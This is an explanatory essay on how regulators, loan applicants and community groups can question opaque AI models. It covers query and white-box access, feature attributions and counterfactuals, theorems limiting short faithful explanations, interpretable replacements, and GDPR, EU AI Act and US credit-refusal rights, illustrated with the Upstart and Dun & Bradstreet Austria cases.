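# How non-specialists can question AI models that have no faithful simple description

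## Who questions opaque models, and what they can get hold of

Some AI models are so complicated that no short description of what they will do is accurate. Lenders use models to approve or refuse loans, employers use them to screen applicants, and the large language models behind chatbots answer questions from the public. Most people who need to know whether a model is fair, honest or safe are not machine-learning specialists. They are regulators, people subject to a decision, community organisations and other members of the public. *Asker* here means any of them. The *developer* is whoever builds the model, and the *deployer* is whoever uses it to make or support decisions. A lender that builds its own credit model is both.

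People who cannot get an accurate summary of a model can still ask narrow questions about it and check the answers. An *audit* is a planned inquiry of this kind into a model's behaviour, whose results go to someone who can act on them. How much an audit can find out depends on the question and on what material the people asking it can obtain.

### One refusal, and who asks about it

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the lender's model refuses her based on several hundred facts about her. She wants to know why, and probably what she would have to change. The state regulator has heard from other applicants like her and suspects that the model turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. A local community group wants to know whether the lender should use the model at all.

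An answer that satisfies one of these questioners is of little use to the others. The applicant needs a statement about her own case, while the regulator needs statistics over thousands of cases. The reason for one refusal hardly helps the regulator, because a model can refuse one group far more often even when every refusal comes with a respectable-looking reason. The applicant can't see such a pattern from her own case. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first report of a law firm that monitored an online lender, warns that opaque credit decisions make discrimination harder for consumers to detect and therefore harder to challenge. Regulators do look for such patterns. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) alleges that the lender, Earnest, failed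 to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting would disproportionately harm non-white and non-citizen borrowers.

The community group's question is partly about the model and partly about what the lender wants it for, what would replace it, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) put 24 people in roughly that group's position. Nearly all had little or no experience of AI. Half considered an algorithm designed to predict the job prospects of Austrian job-seekers, and half considered a wristband that detects falls among elderly people. Each person had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question a researcher for half an hour, unaided for the first 15 minutes and then with a list of questions from AI practitioners.

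The participants asked 388 questions: 187 about the system's specifications (which facts it uses, what mistakes it makes), 89 about its use in practice, 69 about its context and 43 about its data. The 187 probably overstates their interest in technical detail, since they asked many of those questions only after seeing the practitioners' list. Their questions also varied by system. Those about waterproofing and charging were about the wristband, while the jobs algorithm drew 12 of the 18 questions about the intention behind deployment and 13 of the 14 about how the system would change relations between people, in this case the consultant and the job-seeker.

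Only six questions were about how a system would handle a particular case, and three of them took the form "How would the algorithm handle my case?" Nobody in the study had received a decision from either system, so the low count doesn't show that people seldom care about "why me?". Someone who had been refused would presumably ask it at once.

Answers did not reliably leave participants feeling better informed. Four rated their understanding higher at the end, six rated it lower, and most of the others reported no change, although nine had become more confident in their vote. Several felt they were missing something but could not say what, and Schmude and colleagues call these gaps blind spots. One asked how the researcher would have voted. Even though the explanations all drew on the same prepared material, participants split over the jobs algorithm, with five voting in favour, six against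 and one abstaining.

### What a model is

A model is a function, a rule that turns an input into an output. For a credit model, the input is a row of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), one for each fact about the applicant, such as income, debt or months in their current job. The output f(x) is a score, for instance an estimated probability of default. The lender then applies a cut-off, for example refusing anyone above 12%. The developer *trains* the model rather than writing the rule by hand. Training is a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large set of past cases.

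*High-dimensional* means that n, the number of inputs, is large. Upstart, the online lender that Relman Colfax monitored, describes traditional scorecards as combining credit scores with "a handful of other variables". Upstart has an interest in drawing this contrast because it sells the alternative, but the contrast is real. An applicant facing a scorecard with six entries could add up her own points. With 300 inputs, even if each were a plain yes or no, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many for anyone to try.

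A model becomes hard to describe when its inputs interact. Having many inputs isn't enough, since a sum of 300 terms is long but simple. An example of an interaction is a recent change of address that might count heavily against an applicant with a short credit history but make no difference to one with a long history. A model can contain a vast number of such dependencies, and there are proofs that a short summary can then fail.

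A large language model is a function too, but its input is text, which software first cuts into word fragments called tokens. Its output is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this hundreds of times for a single answer.

Each input to a credit model has a name, so a person questioning the model can change one input and hold the others still. The text given to a language model isn't divided into named inputs, and rewording a sentence to alter one thing usually alters several. The software that runs a language model also tends to pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers and a single answer is weak evidence. Unlike a credit model, a language model will produce an explanation of its answer on request, but this explanation comes from the same function and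 needs checking like the rest of its output.

Large language models are neural networks, which carry out many layers of arithmetic between input and output. Along the way, the network computes lists of numbers called *activations*. These change with every input, while the network's *weights* are numbers fixed in training. Many models that work on tables of data are instead collections of decision trees, which have no activations, though a specialist can still inspect their structure.

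### Explanations, and whether they are true

Most explanations of a single decision take one of two forms. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. For example, a short credit history might add four percentage points to an applicant's estimated risk, and a steady income might take off two. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that imitates the original on similar inputs. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and an average score and divides it among the inputs, using a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

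The other form is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, such as "With $3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) say this is arguably the most natural kind of explanation for people, partly because they can follow up with their own "what if?" questions. They also argue that no single method can satisfy everyone with a stake in a decision.

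*On Two XAI Cultures* (2021) draws on an eight-month internship at an American consumer lender to describe what its staff wanted from explainable AI (XAI). The data scientists wanted explanations for debugging the credit model, the compliance staff wanted evidence that it did not discriminate, and the lawyers wanted to know whether it covered every situation the law did. Nearly all the compliance and legal staff had law degrees, and none had a technical degree. They could immediately use a table of approval rates by group, which showed about 7.2% for the baseline group and 6.2% for one of the others, but they would have needed extensive teaching to use SHAP charts. A refused applicant can expect less help than these well-educated employees, who had technical experts as colleagues.

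An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of what the model computes, and merely *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her credit history was too short. That is plausible, but to test it, someone has to lengthen the history in the input, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the score stays the same, the length of her history did not by itself make the difference. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so they need some access to the model, or someone they trust who has it.

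### What an asker can get hold of

The most basic material questioners can get is a model's outputs for inputs they choose. *Query access*, also known as black-box access, provides this without showing the inside of the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect the parts. They argue that every auditor should have at least query access, because it gives evidence about the specific model in question and works whatever is inside the model.

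A test of Upstart shows what people can learn by querying a model. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* reports that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. WSHU (2020) reported that the loan was for $30,000 and that the applicants were otherwise identical. If so, the school made the difference. The test could not show how many real borrowers paid more, or whether Black applicants as a group did worse. Upstart disputed the findings, but its co-founder's reply in Banking Dive addressed Howard students' chances of getting a loan, not what the loan costs them.

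*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure in a model but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that there are none. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which seems too strong. The guarantee holds if the version tested is the version in use and nobody has prepared it for the test, but an outsider may be unable to confirm either condition. Cen and Alur do agree that query access is a minimum and often not enough. An individual applicant usually has less than this minimum, because the only query she has made is her own application.

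She is more likely to receive an explanation from the developer or deployer. It can point her to the inputs that mattered, which she could hardly find alone, but she has to trust that it is faithful to the model. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest party can exploit explanation methods to produce misleading reasons for harmful decisions. Honest developers also have reasons to say little. Sokol and Flach note that someone who can question an explanation system freely may learn enough to copy the model or game it.

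Full access to a model's internal state, meaning its weights and activations, is called white-box access. It can provide evidence that outputs cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With activations, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state differs between users who have called themselves conservative and users who have called themselves liberal. If the classifiers the auditor tries cannot tell the two groups apart, that is stronger evidence against this sort of pandering than any number of transcripts without it, though it is not proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Finding a difference would not show that the model uses it. This work requires specialists, so a non-specialist has to rely on an intermediary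 or on tools that describe activations in words. Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers, so the developer does not have to hand over a copy of the model.

The remaining source is documents about training and use: the data, training procedure, design and internal test results. These come closest to addressing the questions about intention in the Austrian study, which the trained model alone gives no insight into. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's feed-ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An early look at the training procedure might have forced someone to justify the extra weight. But documents cannot establish how the finished model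 behaves, because the same data or procedure can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

Upstart eventually gave outsiders far fuller access to its model and the underlying data than queries allow. Under Upstart's December 2020 agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the firm Relman Colfax used that access to test the model. By then Upstart had changed how it used information about schools, so the firm did not rerun the Howard test, and it took no position on that test. The final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records significant disparities in approval for Black applicants and some differences in price, none of them above the threshold for further review. The firm found no evidence that any single input stood in for race, but its method did not examine combinations of inputs, so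 it could not rule out that some combination did.

Relman Colfax and Upstart had access to the same model and data but still disagreed about what Upstart should do. The dispute was largely over which standard to apply. Relman Colfax believed that a workable alternative model with smaller disparities had probably been available, and it recommended accepting an alternative if its accuracy fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart declined, saying that this would reduce accuracy too much.

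## Why a model may have no faithful short description

Even someone with full access to a model may be unable to summarise it accurately, because some models have no accurate summary. A *summary* here is a description of the whole model that is short enough for a person to read and use to predict the model's outputs. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that such models exist, using a measure of complexity that mathematicians devised in the 1960s. The central proof is sound, but it supports weaker conclusions than Rao draws from it.

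### The argument from length

Rao treats a model as a function, f, and an explanation as another function, g, that takes the same inputs and is simple enough for a person to understand. A page of rules or a small decision tree would count, because a reader can use it to work out an output for any applicant. The explanation's error is how much g disagrees with f, either on the input where they differ most or on average over the inputs that occur in practice.

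The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(g), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function g. A rule such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income" needs only a short program. A table of a million decisions with no pattern needs about a million bits, because the program has to store every decision. The choice of programming language matters little, since switching languages changes K(g) by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on g.

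The main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If an explanation g agreed with the model f on every input, any program for g would also compute f, so it could not be shorter than the shortest program for f. Rudin (2018) had already argued without the mathematics, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original.

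One differing input is a weak guarantee, and counting gives a better idea of how badly short descriptions can fail. A model with 20 yes/no inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applicants. It gives each one a yes or a no, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible models. Suppose descriptions can be up to 1,000 bits long, which is about 125 characters of plain text. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these, and each describes at most one model, so fewer than one model in 2¹⁰⁴⁷⁵⁷⁵ has a description that short. The fraction is still negligible if descriptions can fill a page, which is roughly 24,000 bits.

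For almost all of these models, no short description is even nearly right. Any fixed description and a model chosen at random will agree on about half the cases, as two series of coin tosses would. The chance that they agree on at least three quarters of the roughly one million cases is less than 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰, and it remains negligible even with 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions to try (about 10³⁰¹). So nearly every function disagrees with every 1,000-bit description on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this result for descriptions almost as long as the complete table of answers. The proof only works up to about 18% of that length, but here that is still about 189,000 bits, or eight pages.

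### More inputs, and smaller neighbourhoods

Incomes and debts are numbers rather than yes/no inputs, so Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output has a maximum rate of change as the inputs change. One way to describe a smooth function is to divide the range of each input into bands and list one output for each combination of bands. With ten bands per input, two inputs give 100 combinations, six give a million, and 20 give 10²⁰. If L is the maximum rate of change, δ the error the reader will tolerate and d the number of inputs, the length of the description grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ. With 20 inputs, halving the tolerated error makes the description about a million times longer.

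That formula gives a length that is always sufficient, but it doesn't show that a description has to be that long. Rao offers a second theorem as confirmation, but the minimum length in that theorem grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The counting argument gives a stronger minimum. If each of N combinations of bands gets a small bump, either up or down, there are 2ᴺ possible smooth functions, and most of them need about N bits to describe. The description length therefore does grow exponentially with the number of inputs for the worst smooth functions, but others, such as a weighted sum of 300 inputs, stay easy to describe.

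Real data can make the problem easier. Applicants' income, rent and credit limits tend to move together, so their data do not fill the whole space of possible inputs. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000 for an explanation that only has to be accurate on average.

Explaining a small neighbourhood is easier still. Suppose an extra $1,000 of debt never changes the refused applicant's estimated risk by more than half a percentage point. Her score is then correct, to within one point, for anyone who differs from her only by up to $2,000 of debt. A single number describes that neighbourhood, however complicated the model is elsewhere. Rao claims similarly short descriptions for neighbourhoods of any size, but the proof works only for ones this small. A description of a larger neighbourhood has to include the output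 for each part of it, and the proof doesn't count those outputs in the description's length. A short local description may also be of little use to the applicant. She learns that people almost identical to her get almost the same score, but she wants to know the smallest change that would get her approved.

### How much this proves about real models

Developers train models on data that contain patterns, and a lender would have no use for a function chosen at random. So although the counting argument shows that most functions lack a summary, useful functions may still have one.

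Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to close this gap by bringing in how well the model performs. They measure performance by perplexity, a standard score for language models that is low when the model gives high probability to the correct output. They then prove an inequality:

length of a completely faithful explanation + average log-perplexity ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

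Anyone with a short and complete description of a good model could use it to compress the correct outputs, and nobody can compress those outputs below the length of their shortest possible description. This sets a minimum length for the model's description, up to small terms. So if the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, a complete explanation has to be long.

This covers trained models, but it is weak for a credit model whose output is a single yes or no. An output is never much more complex than its length, so the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality rules out almost nothing. It has more force for models that write essays or produce images, but even there the minimum it guarantees is no longer than a typical output. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. That may be sensible, but their inequality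 does not establish it for credit models.

Another difficulty is that no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so failing to find a short program for a model is weak evidence that none exists. The digits of pi look random, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. If a lender tells a regulator that its model is mathematically impossible to summarise, Rao's theorem cannot support that claim about any particular model, and the regulator can reasonably ask how the lender tried to summarise it.

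Short programs aren't always readable. A few lines of code can scramble 20 inputs the way a cipher scrambles a message, and a person who has the code would still have to run it to predict the output. Suzuki and Wang therefore treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for a readable explanation. Non-specialists are worse off than the theorems imply, because only some short descriptions are readable.

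However, a reader may not need a description that is right for every possible combination of inputs. Suppose two of the 20 inputs are "has never borrowed" and "has missed a loan payment". No real applicant can answer yes to both, so a summary could be wrong about every combination that includes both and still be right about everyone who applies. Rao also claims that any description simpler than the model must have some average error. This example shows that the claim is false when some inputs never occur.

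Rudin tolerates much less error. She argues that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time can't be trusted, because it is wrong for one person in ten and nobody knows which one. How serious this is depends on the use. A regulator estimating approval rates can use a summary that is wrong about 1% of applicants, provided the errors are spread evenly. But a summary that agrees with the model on 99% of applicants could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up the other 1%. A person who has been refused can't tell from the 99% figure whether the summary is right about her.

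### The "regulatory impossibility theorem"

Rao also presents a theorem that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. The proof starts from a model more complex than any description a person could understand. By the earlier theorem, every understandable description of that model is wrong about some input.

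But a description can be wrong about some input without being wrong enough to matter. To argue that the error matters, Rao uses a lower bound on the worst-case error, which is the smallest amount by which any output could differ from the model's. For a model that answers yes or no, that is a complete reversal, though possibly for one imaginary applicant. For a model that reports risk to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, it is 0.01 points, which no regulator would care about. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the model's complexity outgrows human limits, but the bound doesn't grow with complexity. The regulatory theorem in effect restates the earlier trade-off and proves almost nothing more.

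Its policy advice is more useful. Rule-makers can limit the complexity of the models they allow, accept some error in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can follow and look for another form of oversight. Rao recommends that any rule requiring explanations specify how complex they may be, how much error they may contain and what purpose they serve. For instance, an explanation for a refused applicant has to be accurate about cases like hers but need not cover other cases.

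### Why attributions do not fill the gap

A short description can be unreliable even when it covers only one decision and software calculates it from the real model. Feature attributions are descriptions of this kind, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a widely used family of attribution methods cannot be relied on for some of the questions people most want answered.

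The family consists of methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the baseline to this case.

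Suppose a model predicts risk from debt alone. An applicant owes $10,000, her predicted risk is 15%, and the average prediction is 10%. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between her prediction and the average, so debt gets +5 points. Two models can both fit these figures even if paying off $1,000 would lower her predicted risk by a point in one and raise it by a point in the other, because their predictions for people with very different debts can still bring the average to 10%. The attribution is +5 in both cases, so she can't use it to work out whether paying off debt would help, even though debt is the only input.

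Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two ways the model might respond to changes in one input near a given case. No test that uses only the attribution can be guaranteed to tell the two apart better than random guessing. For example, a test guaranteed to recognise one type of model 80% of the time can be guaranteed to recognise the other at most 20% of the time. The result covers *recourse* questions, such as whether raising or lowering an input would improve the outcome. It also covers whether the model responds to an input at all, so an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores the input.

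The theorem applies only when the input can vary continuously around the case, the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The outputs of collections of decision trees change in steps, so they don't strictly meet the formal condition, although the debt example works just as well with steps. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME or the plain gradient, which is the model's rate of change at the exact case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives correct answers about sufficiently small changes.

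Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might matter little in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed inputs and reran the model to see how its output changed, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted the results. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME and gradient methods did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images.

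Their remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, with both on a common scale, and we want to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five randomly chosen queries will detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and will never report one that isn't there. Detecting an effect that may involve ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 queries, which a regulator with query access can easily run but an applicant filling in a web form can't. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on how fast the output changes, and someone has to vouch for that limit. Attributions can still suggest which inputs to query.

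### Replacing the model instead of explaining it

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would replace models that need explaining with *interpretable* ones, whose form is restricted so that people can follow the actual calculation. Her main claim is that interpretable models are usually as accurate, or nearly so, when the data come as a table of meaningful inputs.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The length of the COMPAS form also makes errors likely. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all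 forms will contain a mistake. But Rudin also reports that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but weaker evidence that simple models can replace complicated ones.

A 2018 competition held by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. Entrants were to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators instead entered an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data, and her team's model won one of the prizes.

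A simple model may do so well because many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is Rudin's hypothesis, and it is compatible with Rao's theorem. The simple model is a different model with similar accuracy, not a summary of the complicated one, so a lender that switched to it would refuse some people it used to approve, and vice versa.

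She proposes two rules. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Even the milder rule would help a regulator, who could use the reported figures to check an organisation's claim that its model has to be so complicated.

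Defenders of explanation accept part of the criticism. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) concedes that explanations added after the fact only approximate what a black box does, and cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. The two sides disagree more about whether black boxes are worth using. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, calls them "generally unnecessary" because well-designed interpretable models are generally as accurate.

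*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds by comparing a black box with an interpretable additive model. Given one positive and one negative case, the black box ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time, the additive model 90.0%, and a predictor rebuilt from the black box's SHAP values 89.5%. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy, while its explanations convey nearly as much as the interpretable model would. Whether 1.7 percentage points justify an opaque model depends on the decision at stake, and a lender and a refused applicant may well disagree. The figures also don't resolve Bilodeau's objection, because SHAP values can be good for predicting outcomes across many people and still point one applicant in the wrong direction.

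Interpretable replacements are hardest to find for models that take raw text or pixels as input. Rudin concedes that interpretability is harder to define for images, though she describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are nearly as accurate as the networks they were derived from. For chatbots, nobody has produced an interpretable model with comparable abilities. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, make a version of her case to policymakers but explicitly exclude generative AI. (All three work for a machine-learning company, and their paper showcases a new technique for building explainable models.) Replacement is also a decision for legislators and deployers, so it doesn't help someone whom an opaque model has already refused.

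### Cases, averages and universal claims

A non-specialist can still ask a narrower question than "how does the model work?" An appendix to Rudin's paper shows how much difference this makes. A model might refuse a loan to anyone who meets any one of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. The complete list might fill several pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one condition that she met, because meeting it guarantees refusal whatever else is in her file. That reason is short and completely faithful, even though the model is long and hard to read. Fixing that one problem might not get her the loan, however, since she may meet other conditions too.

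Someone can still run a model that nobody can write out as a list. To find out whether an applicant would have been approved with $3,000 less debt, they can change the debt figure and run the model again. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, one query answers the question for that version of the model. This works however complex the model is, because the model does the calculation. The theorems don't rule it out, because they limit descriptions that have to reproduce every output, and this question is about a single output.

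Measuring a model's average behavior doesn't require a summary of the model either. A regulator who wants to know what share of Black applicants the model refuses can run it on a random sample of them. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size, not on how complicated the model is.

Suppose instead that the lender makes a claim about every possible input, such as that no applicant would ever be refused for having paid off debt. A single counterexample would refute this, but confirming it by queries would mean trying every possible applicant, which is feasible with 20 yes/no inputs but not with 300. The lender can generally support such a claim only by pointing to how the model was built, for example if it was trained under a constraint that estimated risk never rises as debt falls.

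## What people and regulators have a right to ask

A refused loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so she depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her. In the European Union (EU), her main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the regulation doesn't define "meaningful". The EU's highest court had to interpret the phrase in a dispute over a cheap phone contract.

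### The €10 phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman identified as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as too low. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. Yet the information it gave her showed very good credit standing.

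The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give a proper explanation. The company went to court, arguing that trade secret protection covered everything it had not already disclosed, and lost in 2019. It still disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what information she still needed from the company. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor in the score, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked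 the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires the company to disclose.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The company must explain the model even if it is complex. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

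The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court still has to decide the case itself.

The suggested answer is a statement such as "With €3,000 less debt, you would have passed", which covers only one person and one change. This avoids the need for a concise and faithful explanation of the whole model. The ruling seems at first to require such an explanation for any model, however complex, but it may not exist.

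The ruling comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation with the word "actually". The Court of Justice says the company must explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it described to CK. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision really rested on what the company told her. The Court of Justice did not grant her this. It pointed out only that she has a separate right to see her own data and check that they are correct.

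Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, see a serious weakness in letting companies choose which examples to give. Suppose a refused applicant would have been approved if she had owed €3,000 less, or if she had lived in a richer district. If the lender mentions only the debt, its explanation is true but hides the fact most likely to cause it legal trouble. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that scoring companies have an interest in choosing flattering examples, and that outsiders can't easily detect this without access to the model. They propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, examine the model and produce standardised explanations.

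They also complain that the court has denied consumers the formula, which experts could have used to help them. This slightly overstates the judgment. The court held that a formula is not a sufficient explanation and that companies need not always disclose one, and it did not forbid courts from ordering disclosure. In practice, though, an applicant who wants an independent expert to examine the model will probably have to fight for access.

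### Trade secrets

If a company believes that a full answer would expose its trade secrets or other people's personal data, under the ruling it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

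This gives the disputed information to someone who could check the explanation. But an authority deciding what to disclose does not have to test whether the explanation is faithful, and it may not have the staff to do so.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only when a machine made the decision alone. Langenbucher and Bauer note that the Court of Justice treats calculating a credit score as an automated decision in itself, so the right applies to companies like Dun & Bradstreet even when another firm issues the refusal. The right may still not apply when a lender's loan officer seriously considers the model's output alongside other evidence.

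Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on an AI system's output, including decisions in which people take part. The person affected asks the deployer for an explanation, even if another company built the model. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right under Article 86 applies to the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those in critical infrastructure. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* notes that the list includes assessing creditworthiness. A person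 may have a claim under Article 86 if an employer rejects her on the basis of a language model's ranking of job applications, but not if a chatbot gives her a bad answer, because nobody has then made a decision about her.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements" of the decision. This may not require explaining the model itself. A lender might say that the model estimates the risk of default, that a loan officer reviews the estimate, and that high debt and a short credit history led to the refusal. Article 86 does not specify whether the lender must also explain how the model produced its estimate, and a lender that bought the model may not know.

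EU or national law can restrict the right, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An applicant refused by a machine alone would therefore normally rely on the GDPR.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed parts of it. The amended Article 113 delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of developers and deployers.

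Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed high-risk rules, and the amended Article 113 doesn't mention it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations that the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, people have been able to demand explanations under Article 86 since August 2026. This also fits the reasons given for the delay. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and a lender doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it refused someone a loan.

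A lender could reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. Its better argument is probably Article 111(2). For high-risk systems that came onto the market or into use before the postponed date, this provision applies the Act to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Taken literally, this exempts every system that could produce a decision before 2 December 2027, since it would already be in use.

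A court might read the exemption more narrowly. According to the regulation's own commentary, the exemption is meant to let companies keep selling existing systems without new certification, not to deny explanations. But the text is unclear, and until a court settles the matter, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

The exemption will matter after 2027 too. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring system marketed before the new date, which may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone significantly changes it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. Lenders retrain their credit models from time to time, and it is debatable whether retraining alone would count as a significant change.

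### Credit refusals in the United States, and British guidance

American law has no general equivalent of Article 15, but for decades it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies no matter how much of the decision was automated.

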